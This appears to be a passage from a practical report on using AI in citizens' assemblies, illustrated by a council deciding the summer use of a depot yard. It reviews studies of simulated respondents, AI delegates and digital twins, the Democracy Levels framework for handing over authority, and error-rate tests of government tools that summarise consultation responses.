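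Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found the same pattern in three US presidential elections. Two models predicted how survey respondents had voted from details such as age, education and ideology. About 85% of the predictions were right, but for some groups the predicted vote share was off by 10 points or more. Taking the majority answer from several runs did not help because the model repeated its mistakes. Telling it to be fair could double the error for a group. Leaving education out of the profiles cut the largest error among education groups by 64% for one model, while leaving out race raised the average group error by more than 40%. The researchers needed the real votes to tell which changes helped.

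Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers also needs a baseline. Votes are fairly easy to predict when a person's ideology is known, but many attitudes are not. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On US social attitudes, the best model only matched the table's accuracy of 59%. On values across 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table. But when asked for probabilities instead of single answers, most of the models came close to the overall spread of human answers.

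The models in that study also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. When Chen and colleagues used the models to find which group held an attitude most strongly, the result was wrong in at least half of the cases, and larger models were no better.

Deliberation also benefits from people whose opinions do not fit the usual pattern, such as a homeowner who wants flats next door because her son cannot find one. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether simulated samples include such people. They compared respondents on 100 survey questions and calculated

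coverage gap = *D*(real → simulated) / *D*(real → real),

where *D* is the distance within which 95% of real respondents find their closest match. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers real people as well as another human sample would. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two US surveys. A crude program that drew each answer separately, in the same proportions as the human answers, did better on both surveys, with 1.16 and 1.25. That program had the advantage of using the real answers, and some models caught up with it under stronger settings. But it ignores every connection between one answer and another, so it is a low bar.

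In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared simulated deliberation with a real 2017 panel of South Korean citizens, which considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers created 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents, giving each agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. They ran the deliberation with six models.

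| Stage | Real panel for resuming | Simulated panels for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result. The simulated discussion had little effect on this outcome, since hiding the agents' messages from one another changed the final results by at most nine points. The simulated discussion had three rounds of messages, while the real one lasted three days and included experts and moderators. This difference may account for part of the mismatch, but it cannot explain why one model started 32 points too high and another 28 points too low.

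Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to find arguments rather than to predict opinions. The council could ask a model for objections to building on the depot site and give the assembly any that the planners missed. The agents in the study produced varied arguments for both sides, but the researchers had no data to check whether real people would make the same ones.

Another risk of simulating a marginalised group is that later decision-makers may treat the result as established fact once it enters the official record, as Luo and colleagues warn. They argue that such results should not play a significant role unless the people concerned have helped to calibrate the simulation and check it against their own experience. In the depot case, the council can ask the van dwellers directly instead of simulating them.

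### AI delegates and digital twins

An AI delegate has an advantage over a simulated participant, because a real person instructs it and can correct it. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that would evaluate each proposed law and vote as its owner would. This would let people take part in far more decisions than they have time to consider themselves, as long as the agent represents their views accurately.

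Research on digital twins, models built to answer as one person, gives some idea of how well an agent could know this. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Gudiño-Rosero used data from 267 volunteers in Brazil, who made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. He trained six models on data from half the volunteers and used them to predict the other half's choices from their demographic details and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time and the next best 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

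The predictions also helped to estimate what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were. Adding predicted choices for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points, so the method helps most when there is very little data. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were more accurate for left-leaning and university-educated volunteers. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazil's population.

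Evidence is mixed on whether more information about each person would solve the problem. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI delegates for shareholder votes, cites evidence that personal context makes models more accurate and less biased. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with those people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies.

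| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy (1 = perfect) | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers made the twins slightly better at ranking people by how keen they were on something, but hardly any better at predicting a person's actual answer. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Newer models were not much better, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.23.

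Habermolt tested delegates in public use. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and then joins new deliberations at intervals the user chose, without consulting them again. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 within a deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same phrase. These results suggest that the model's tendencies were displacing the users' views, although people who agree also write similar things, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

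Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email prompted them to check one recent action. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so a council could not treat an uncorrected opinion as one the resident had approved.

Delegates could also make influence less equal. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated budget discussions and measured how close the final budget was to the one each person wanted. People gained influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Agents that spoke later also did better, as did those based on Claude Opus 5. Two residents with the same opinion could therefore have unequal influence because one gave better instructions or used a better model.

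The same researchers then recruited 746 people in the United States. Each person tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an AI delegate to such a discussion, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending a delegate and 6.1 for the single AI.

Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire on which direct participation scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single AI and delegates scored 0.26 above it (0.26 / 0.38 = 68%). The figure is lower on other measures, at 58% in the direct comparison out of 10 and 40% in ratings collected during the discussions. In "direct participation",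 one person talked to four AI agents, so the experiment did not compare delegates with deliberation among people. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison.

### What paid online experiments lack

Unlike simulations, experiments like this one can show whether real people understand the process and how they rate it. Random assignment also helps separate the effect of the process from differences between participants. But the budgets were imaginary, and no policy depended on the results of the Habermas Machine experiments either. A real decision adds six conditions, and omitting any one of them undermines a particular conclusion about practice.

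Most obviously, simulations and online experiments lack real stakes. Participants lose nothing by endorsing a statement, so high endorsement does not show that people will accept the same result when it affects them, as it would if they lived beside the depot and faced the possibility of three years of building work. The absence of stakes can also make people careless. Lavi notes that opinions may become capricious when those who give them bear no responsibility for the consequences.

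Participants in online experiments are usually strangers who will never meet again. In a community where people know each other, an assembly member might share a table with their landlord or their child's teacher. People who speak frankly and change their minds in an anonymous experiment may not do so in front of someone they will see next week.

Paid experiments don't attract the lobbying that a real decision about valuable land would. Developers, residents' associations and other organised interests have the time to learn how the system works. Suppose the council uses the method that guarantees large groups a place on a list of five statements. If a campaign added 750 scripted comments to the 3,000 real ones, its comments would make up a fifth of the total, enough to guarantee it a place on the list. A method that represents honest participants fairly may not do so when some participants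 try to manipulate it.

Short experiments also reveal little about dropout over weeks. An online survey takes minutes, but an assembly may take several weekends, and a group that is balanced at the start may not be balanced by the end. If the depot assembly starts with 25 renters and 25 owners, and ten renters and two owners leave before the final vote, renters fall from 50% to 39% of the members.

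Participants in an experiment mostly see the information that researchers give them, but members of a real assembly may also see press coverage. A local newspaper might report between the two weekends that the assembly is planning to "give away" the depot, and members would return having read the story and argued about it at home. A change of opinion that balanced briefings produced in an experiment might then shrink or reverse. The newspaper's readers would also judge the assembly without having taken part, so participants' ratings cannot be used to measure public trust.

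An experiment usually ends before any institution can refuse the result. Anthis and colleagues asked about fairness immediately after each process, when nobody had rejected the result. A resident who calls an assembly fair when it ends may feel differently six months later if the council has ignored the result. Satisfaction with a process therefore does not show that people would take part again after a refusal.

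Field experiments inside real assemblies can supply some of these conditions, but they need an institution with a decision to make.

### When to stop simulating

The council should move to a pilot when its remaining questions are about behaviour that appears only when the stakes are real, and when the harm from a failed trial would be small and reversible. To check this, it can list its open questions and ask whether another simulation could change its plans.

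| Open question | Can simulation answer it? | Harm if a trial fails | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool lose comments written in Polish? | Yes | Avoidable, since a test can find the fault | Keep simulating |
| Will renters come back for the second weekend? | No | Small: the council can recruit again | Run a pilot |
| Will people who lose the vote accept a temporary use of the site? | No | Small: the use ends after one summer | Run a pilot |
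| Will residents accept a permanent use chosen by AI delegates? | No | Large and hard to undo | Choose a smaller decision |

The last question shows why both conditions matter. More simulation would not answer it, but a trial on the permanent use of the site could do lasting damage. The council can instead test delegates on a smaller decision that people still care about. It should also ask who would bear the harm. The council might see closing the site to vans for one summer as a small, reversible step, but the people who live there might not see it that way.

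One objection to real trials is that they use up public trust. Luo and colleagues point out that introducing a new technology uses political capital, and that a failed pilot can make wider use impossible. They cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, after which public opinion of nuclear power took more than forty years to recover. This risk seems to favour simulating for as long as possible.

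The objection is a good reason to keep early trials small, but extra simulation would only postpone the risk. If renters are not going to return for the second weekend, the council will find out either from an assembly of 50 people or from a larger programme that it has already promised will represent the city. Finding out later would probably damage trust more. Luo and colleagues warn that a faulty simulation used for an important decision can also turn the public against the technology. How much trust a small pilot risks depends largely on what the council promises. The council should not ask residents to give up two weekends if it does not intend to respond. If it tells them in advance what is uncertain and how it will respond, a technical failure need not look like a broken promise.

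## Choosing the decision, the host institution and the pilot's authority

Before the council buys any software, it has to decide what to ask residents, which body will respond to them and how much power to hand over. It should then publish those decisions. Several public bodies have made mistakes in these decisions that better software would not have prevented.

### A decision that suits a pilot

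The decision should stay open from the start of the process to the end. Involve's *Clear purpose*, guidance from a British participation charity, advises hosts not to commission an assembly on a question they have already settled, and to declare at the start what the assembly cannot change. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide from a non-profit that promotes assemblies, allows at least two months for securing a commitment and designing the process, and a further two for the lottery. If the council wants a plan for the depot by June, it should begin around October and make no decision of its own in the meantime.

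The host must also have the power to carry out the recommendations. If the assembly asked for a new bus stop and a regional authority ran the buses, the council could only pass the request on. Involve accepts a few such recommendations, as long as the host can act on the core ones.

People need a reason to give up their time. *Democracy as Approximation* (Ovadya, 2024) treats attention as a scarce resource. The depot assembly would use 1,200 hours (50 members at 24 hours each), which is too much for a minor decision such as the colour of a fence. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when it affects third parties, they cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the resources required. A summer of loud concerts beside people's bedrooms would meet all three conditions.

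The pilot needs a reversible decision, but this can conflict with choosing a topic that suits deliberation. The OECD's *Executive summary* of its comparative study finds that deliberation suits dilemmas about values, complex trade-offs and long-term issues, and long-term decisions are often the hardest to undo. A host can avoid this conflict by asking about a trial. South Australia's government, for example, asked residents what it could trial to help motorists and cyclists share the roads safely. The council could likewise ask about a trial at the depot lasting a single summer.

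A suitable remit would be: "The depot yard will stand empty for two years before building starts. How can we use it this summer, for up to €150,000, in a way that is fair to neighbours and to the people who live there now?" An unsuitable one would be: "Do you support the council's plan to clear the depot and build 120 homes, and how can we improve local transport?"

| Test | Summer use of the yard | The plan for 120 homes |
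|---|---|---|
| Is the decision open? | The council has not chosen a use | The council has already approved the plan |
| Can the host act? | The council owns the yard and has the money | A regional authority runs the buses |
| Is it worth people's time? | Members can shape something they will live beside | Members can change little that matters |
| Can the city undo it? | The use ends in September | The homes will stand for decades |
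| Does the wording show the trade-off? | It names the budget and the competing claims | It joins two questions and presents one solution |

Carson's *Framing the Remit* compares questions that Australian hosts put to residents between 2009 and 2018. The utility Yarra Valley Water asked how to balance price and service fairly for everyone, which made the trade-off plain. Noosa's council asked how to manage its river better, what role the council should play and what resources it should apply. The council wanted to know whether to take over the river's management, but jurors could not tell this from the remit and got caught up in debating the current management. Carson recommends testing a draft remit on someone outside the organising group.

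Carson also advises against yes-or-no questions, though not as a fixed rule. South Australia asked under what circumstances, "if any", it could store nuclear waste from other countries. Some people involved thought this was too close to a yes-or-no question, while others pointed out that participants valued being able to refuse.

People also wanted opposing things on nuclear waste. New information can improve a plan for nearly everyone when people share an aim, such as making it easier to eat well, but when their aims conflict, any clear answer leaves some of them worse off. Suppose half of the depot's neighbours want a night market until midnight and the other half want quiet after eight. If each option has 90% support in one half and 10% in the other, both have a bridging score of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). A statement such as "The yard should welcome everyone" might have 70% support in both halves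 and score 0.49. A tool that ranks statements by agreement would put this vague statement first, even though it would not settle when the yard should close.

Opposed groups also have more reason to try to capture the process. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* (Ryan, Parry and colleagues, 2022) reports that observers thought interest groups had infiltrated the second South Australian jury on nuclear waste. The government feared that trying to fix the problem would look like jury tampering, and it was in effect forced to accept the jury's recommendation against a waste facility. By 2022 the state had not convened another jury.

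A first pilot should still involve some conflict. If everyone likes the result, the council can't learn whether people who wanted a different one would accept it as fair, which is called losers' consent. Deciding a disputed closing time for one summer would create losers but limit what they lose.

Even a well-worded question is of little use if the host has already decided the answer. Gdańsk, in Poland, held citizens' assemblies in 2016 and 2017, and the mayor promised to treat their recommendations as binding. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies* reports that the city carried out about 75% of the recommendations. But at least 11% became policy for other reasons, such as national law, so the assemblies could have been responsible for the adoption of at most 64%. Officials had planned or even carried out some of the measures before the assemblies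 met, and people involved described the process as a way to legitimise them.

Residents can often spot a remit of this kind before the first meeting. The council may already have signed a contract or announced an opening date, or the briefing may give costs for only one option. After the assembly, residents can compare its recommendations with council minutes from the previous year. If most of the ideas were already in the minutes, the assembly may have served mainly to approve them.

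### A host that will still be there to answer

The host should be the body that can approve the recommendations. The planning department could organise the depot assembly, but if only the full council can release the money, the full council should make the promise. Smith writes in *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land* that assemblies have had meaningful effects where authorities also prepared themselves to receive the recommendations, often by continuing to support the members after the process ended.

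Support from only one side of politics makes a host unreliable and can distort recruitment. In Swissinfo's *Are citizens' assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (2026), the political scientist Rikki Dean warns that people increasingly see assemblies as a left-wing project. If right-wing voters stay away, a representative sample becomes hard to recruit. Ryan and colleagues ask whether parliaments should commission assemblies, which would spread the risks and rewards across parties.

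Germany's experience suggests that having a parliament as host may not be enough to get an assembly's recommendations acted on. In May 2023 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, set up an assembly on nutrition, which published its recommendations in January 2024. Parliament debated them that March and sent them to committees, but according to a Bundestag motion, early elections cut the work short. *Ideas on nutrition not implemented before election* (2025), by Mehr Demokratie, a group that campaigns for assemblies, reports that the committee handed over only a progress report in February 2025.

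The next governing coalition agreed to hold more assemblies, but parliament's president dissolved the unit that organised them. *'A terrible signal'* (2025) quotes Mehr Demokratie's complaint that the new majority had so far ignored the nutrition assembly's results. Humanistische Union, a civil rights group that criticised the closure, writes that the coalition could not agree on a new assembly and that the president wanted to avoid any impression that parliament was losing importance.

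An announcement often shows whether anyone will have to respond to the pilot's result. Thanking residents for their "input" without naming who will reply or when is a warning sign. So is a reply date after the next election, unless the promise also applies to the next council.

### Six levels of authority

Ovadya and colleagues use a scale called the Democracy Levels, inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, to describe how much power a host hands over. At L0, an authority decides alone. Each higher level passes one more role to a democratic process, which informs the decision at L1, specifies it at L2, makes it binding at L3, starts automatically at L4 and governs its own rules at L5. A level applies to one area of decisions, so the council could use L2 for the depot yard and L0 for parking charges.

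| Level | What the process does | The depot yard this summer |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | Officials choose the use |
| L1: inform | Gives advice when the authority wants it, on a remit the authority chose | Members recommend "something for families", and the council decides what to do with the advice |
| L2: specify | Produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance | Members write a plan with uses, opening hours and costs; the council can reject parts only on published grounds |
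| L3: bind | Makes a decision that the authority cannot veto if it is feasible and within the remit | The council carries out the plan unless an agreed check finds it unlawful or unworkable |
| L4: initiate | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and makes a binding decision | Whenever city land stands empty for six months, an assembly decides its temporary use |
| L5: govern | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes in this area, with checks between bodies | Residents' bodies can change the six-month rule, the method of selection and the software |

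The practical difference between L1 and L2 is that if the council does nothing, an L1 recommendation lapses but an L2 plan takes effect. Members must also be more specific at L2, because officials cannot carry out "something for families" without further decisions. The Habermas Machine's group statements would need more work before they could be used at L2, since Ovadya and colleagues judge them not directly actionable.

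L2 also requires the host to set its rules in advance. Anthropic, an AI company, asked a roughly representative group of Americans for principles that a model should follow, then removed duplicates and changed some of the wording. Ovadya and colleagues write that this was arguably L1, but could have been L2 if Anthropic had set out beforehand how it would edit the principles and accept or reject them.

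At L3 the council gives up its veto, but the plan must still be feasible and within the remit. The council can also limit how long the decision binds it, in this case to one summer. It matters who judges feasibility, because if the council's own finance director can declare any plan unworkable, the council has in effect kept its veto.

Gdańsk's promise combined L1 and L3. According to an account published by newDemocracy, an Australian research foundation, the mayor agreed to treat a recommendation as binding if at least 80% of members supported it. In a depot assembly of 50, this would take 40 votes, so a proposal with 38 would remain advice. The threshold keeps a narrow majority from binding the host, but it also lets any 11 members prevent a binding result.

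Gdańsk also has a rule that resembles L4. newDemocracy's *Embedding Deliberative Democracy in Poland* (2018) explains that the mayor must consider an assembly if residents collect 1,000 signatures and must convene one at 5,000, about 1% of the population. The OECD's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* includes similar public rights to demand a process, as well as compulsory deliberation before certain decisions. These arrangements reach L4 only if the results also bind the authority. But a trigger can matter even when the results aren't binding. The law in Brussels and Wallonia provides for deliberative committees, yet Swissinfo reports that politicians have started no new ones since 2024.

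At L5, the council would no longer control the rules for temporary uses of empty land. It could not cancel an assembly, shorten its timetable or replace its software without the agreement of the residents' bodies. This protects the process from an unwilling council, but those bodies would need checks on one another to stop any of them from extending its own power. Ovadya and colleagues illustrate L5 with a hypothetical case, and their real examples go no higher than L4.

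A high level does not make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues place the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4, although the board was not designed to represent the public. They assess the quality of a process separately from its level, and warn that moving to a higher level with a weak process could bind an authority to a bad decision.

### Using the Levels Decision Tool

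To help an authority choose a level, Ovadya and colleagues provide the Levels Decision Tool, a list of questions about the decision and its setting. Arrows show whether a "yes" is a reason for a higher level, a lower one or, depending on the context, either. The questions cover trust, conflict inside and outside the organisation, government pressure, collective intelligence, feasibility, resources, speed, adaptability and novelty. The council might answer some of them like this:

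| Question | Answer for the depot yard | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision have significant effects on others? | Yes, on neighbours and van dwellers | Higher |
| Do conflicts between powerful groups lead to inaction? | Yes, a dispute kept the yard shut last summer | Higher |
| Does local knowledge help? | Yes, residents know about noise and access | Higher |
| Does existing law already settle it? | Partly, through fire and soil rules | Slightly lower |
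| Is it an emergency? | No | No reason to go lower |
| Is there money to repeat the process? | Not yet | Rules out L4 and L5 for now |
| Is handing over such a decision new? | Yes | Either: it may earn respect, but the risks are unknown |

The tool has no weights or total score, so it cannot calculate a level from the answers. Here the answers are good reasons to choose L2, which would give residents more than an advisory role while still letting the council stop an unsafe plan. A council with less experience might reasonably choose L1, and one that residents deeply distrust might need L3 to persuade them to take part.

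A host that answers these questions alone may find reasons to keep its power. It could ask a residents' group to complete the tool separately, then publish both sets of answers. Ovadya and colleagues intend the tool for advocates and other stakeholders as well as authorities.

It is better to choose a modest level and keep to it than to promise more and retreat. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' assembly on climate "unfiltered", but Swissinfo reports that the authorities carried out very few of the 150. It cites a scholarly analysis suggesting that the reversal may have increased distrust of political institutions. If Macron had openly offered only L1, members would have had less hope of influence but also less reason to feel deceived.

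### What the host should publish

The council should publish its commitment before it sends the invitations. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2023)6* (2023) advises that member states give each process a clear mandate, including a timetable, resources and a plan for following up the results, and that decision makers explain their choices when they do not follow the results. The OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox* describes replying to each recommendation with reasons, which makes it harder for the council to accept the easy ones and ignore the rest.

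The reply needs a date and a named office, so that the duty to reply passes to whoever holds the office after an election. The grounds for refusal should be specific enough for an outsider to check. An outsider can check "the plan costs more than €150,000", but "the plan is not in the public interest" could cover any plan the council dislikes. The same grounds should apply to amendments, which can alter a result as much as a refusal can. An opinion piece in The Journal, an Irish news site, criticises the government for departing from a cross-party committee's draft wording in two referendums. The committee had based its draft on an assembly's recommendations. Voters rejected both of the government's proposals.

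Residents should also know who pays for the assembly. If a developer with an interest in the depot funded it, even a fair result would look suspect. Disclosure also protects the host, because opponents can use unclear funding as a reason to stop the process. In late February 2026, Geneva's cantonal government cancelled an assembly on democracy that was due to start in March, after a majority in the cantonal parliament opposed it. A thousand people had already registered. According to Swissinfo, that majority complained that the project lacked a "specific mandate", and critics also questioned the transparency of its funding.

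Geneva stopped its assembly before it could produce a result. A host with unlimited power to stop an assembly could also wait to see a draft and stop it if the draft was unwelcome. Residents can look for warning signs, such as a sudden "review" after a draft leaks, a postponement with no new date, or a complaint about cost from officials who approved the budget. DemocracyNext recommends leaving final decisions about the process to an independent coordinating team, and describes an oversight group that can settle disputes. Such a group could have helped in South Australia, where the government felt unable to correct the jury's recruitment itself.

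The commitment should name each AI tool, its task, its limits and the person who checks its work. Ovadya and colleagues note, for example, that the Habermas Machine does not give participants information, that people could skew its result by misstating their opinions, and that its final text does not show which groups supported or opposed each point. A member who knows these limits can ask for a briefing or a record of dissent.

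For the summer pilot, a short commitment at L2 could read:

> The council asks 50 residents, chosen by lot, to decide how the city will use the depot yard from 1 June to 30 September. The council has not chosen a use. The plan may cost up to €150,000 and must leave room for the people who live on the site now. The assembly will deliver its plan by 15 March. The council will reply to every part in public by 14 April, even if its membership changes, and any part it has not answered by then takes effect. The council may refuse or amend a part only if it is unlawful, fails an independent safety inspection, exceeds the budget or falls outside the remit. It will publish the evidence and give members one meeting to revise that part. An independent organisation will run the assembly, and the council will pay the full cost and publish the accounts. Only the oversight panel may suspend or end the assembly,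 and only because of compromised recruitment, danger to members or a serious data breach. The panel will publish its reasons within two days. AI will transcribe discussions and sort written comments into themes. Staff will check the themes against the original comments, which members may also read. Members will write the plan and vote on it. AI will not vote or predict anyone's vote. The council will publish the name, version and known limits of every tool. The oversight panel will report in October on what the council carried out.

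The council should adopt this text by formal vote, after its lawyers have checked that a plan can legally take effect without a second vote. If a second vote is required, the council could promise to hold it by 14 April, but would have to admit that the result is not fully L2. The text includes the October report because even a promise that the host calls binding can go unchecked. In Gdańsk, according to the Deliberative Democracy Digest, neither the authorities nor the stakeholders were interested in monitoring what happened to the recommendations.

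## Checking the AI's work before and during the pilot

For the depot yard, the council promised that staff would check the AI's themes against residents' original comments. Assembly members will read a few pages of themes instead of thousands of comments, so they are unlikely to notice if something is missing or wrong. The council therefore needs to test the tool on old comments before the pilot, then check the themes it produces during the pilot before the assembly sees them.

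### What makes a summary faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an AI summary or statement reports what participants said, including minority views. A summary can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true, because it can leave out something important. Beth Simone Noveck, who teaches public servants how to consult the public, proposes a broad standard in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*. She wants AI summaries to stay true to what people said, preserve disagreement, link to the evidence, let people contest them, and connect clearly to decisions.

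Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, illustrates the failures with an imagined consultation on healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish responses are about undocumented residents' access to care, but the summary files them under "access and affordability". Participants are also split between rural clinics and urban hospitals, which the summary turns into broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Similar failures could occur at the depot:

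| Failure | Residents' comments | Text of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped minority view | 40 van dwellers ask where they will go | "Other concerns" |
| Invented agreement | Half want a night market and half want quiet after eight | "Residents want a welcoming yard" |
| Softened disagreement | "If you close the site, we will go to court" | "Some residents would like further discussion" |
| Majority-language framing | Polish speakers want a shelter where the warehouse minibus stops at 5 a.m. | "Residents want better public transport" |

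When an AI summary softens the tone of its source, the change is easy to mistake for good writing. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of news summaries, found that the summaries were less negative in tone than the original articles. That may improve a news story, but a council may need to know that a resident is angry.

### What the UK government's tests found

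The UK government has published detailed error rates for two tools that it helped to build. One is Consult, from the Incubator for AI, a government team that develops software for public services. Consult proposes themes for each consultation question, officials edit the list, and language models then label every response with the themes it mentions. The team compares these labels with a human reviewer's. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer accepts, and recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. The F1 score combines them:

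F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a comment mentions noise and parking, but the tool records only noise. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. A score of 1 would mean complete agreement.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test on a live consultation, which the Scottish Government held on cosmetic procedures such as fillers. The average F1 score was 0.76, and reviewers left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses. The ranking of themes by frequency changed little overall, though on four of the six questions one theme moved by four or five places.

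Consult was much worse at noticing that a theme was missing from its list. Reviewers marked responses as "Other" 793 times, compared with 47 times for Consult. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so Consult had recorded some people as giving no reason when a reviewer could see one. Reviewers sometimes used "Other" for negative comments, or because they had forgotten a theme already on the list, rather than for a new theme. They later found that Consult's first, longer list had included most of the missing themes, which is a good reason to keep that list available during the audit.

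A second report with the same title, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. This evaluation is far larger, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses to individual questions. The tool scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The team concludes that the tool's labels matched reviewers' labels more closely than reviewers matched one another.

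That comparison makes the tool look better than it should, because reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own. Suppose Consult labels a comment "noise", one reviewer adds "parking" and another adds "litter". Each reviewer's labels have an F1 score of 0.67 with Consult's, but only 0.5 with each other's. Two people who edit the same starting point often end up closer to it than to each other, even if the starting point is poor. The two scores also came from different phases of the test, and experts gave more feedback on the themes in between.

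The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes two ways of testing a tool that the department developed with the Alan Turing Institute. In live pilots, reviewers corrected the tool's labels. In blind tests, researchers compared its labels with ones that people had produced without seeing the AI's answer.

| Test | Did people see the AI's labels first? | F1 score, AI against people |
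|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Transport tool, live pilots | Yes | 0.93 |
| Transport tool, blind tests | No | 0.75 |

The transport tool also found 90% of the final themes in the live pilots, but only 75% of the human themes in the blind tests. The pilots and blind tests used different questions, so people seeing the AI's answer may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a council that wants to know how often the tool is wrong should rely on the blind-test figure.

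Errors also build up from one step to the next, because a theme that the model misses when it generates themes cannot appear among the labels it assigns later. In its blind test of labelling, the transport department gave its tool themes written by people. It cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which a language model had to generate the themes as well as assign them, and the best F1 score was 0.45.

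Some other measures make mistakes hard to see. The department reports that its tool and human reviewers agreed on more than 92% of individual labelling decisions, but most comments mention only a few of the possible themes. If there are 20 themes and a comment mentions two, a tool that assigns no themes still agrees with the reviewer on 18 of the 20 decisions, or 90%.

These evaluations offer little evidence about small groups. When the Incubator for AI compared theme rankings in the benefits consultation, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because small changes in their frequency can move them many places in the ranking. The van dwellers' concern, which appeared in 40 of 3,000 comments (1.3%), would be left out under that rule. Reviewers also found that 4.5% of responses made a point that no theme covered. The team takes this as reassurance that the list missed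 no common concerns, but 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, which could include several uncommon ones.

People who built the tools also ran all of these tests. They published their methods and weaknesses in unusual detail, but Weinberg argues for independent testing. The need for it has grown as routine checks have become lighter. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reviewing every response, though officials would still check the themes and explore the results on a dashboard.

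### Tests on deliberation summaries

Summaries are harder to score than comment labels because they have no single right answer. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five language models summarise them. New participants wrote their own opinion on a question, then rated a summary on how well it captured that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for making policy. The researchers trained a scoring model on these 4,500 sets of ratings and used it to compare 18 language models.

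The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions and varied with the order in which the models received the opinions. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. Newer models have since overtaken them, so current error rates may be lower. The council can check by testing its own tool on an old consultation.

The council should not leave that test to another language model. When the researchers asked general-purpose models to rate the summaries, the correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.4. The researchers' own specially trained scorer reached about 0.48. Some of the disagreement may arise because only one person gave each rating, and people differ. But the correlations are too weak for the council to rely on these scores to judge whether a particular summary is fair.

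### An audit in both directions

An auditor can work back from the summary to the comments by splitting the summary into single claims and listing the comments that support each one. "Most residents want events, but neighbours worry about noise" contains a claim about numbers and a claim about content, which need different evidence. The 2026 news audit applied this method to 41,331 summaries, with a language model as the checker. On average, the source article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the checker could not verify the remaining 15% or so. A consultation summary is harder to check because it draws on thousands of texts instead of one.

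Tracing claims in this way catches invented claims, but it can miss false agreement. Residents who want a night market and residents who want quiet might both support "a welcoming yard", so a claim that they agree would pass. For every claim of agreement, staff should therefore look for comments from people who disagree.

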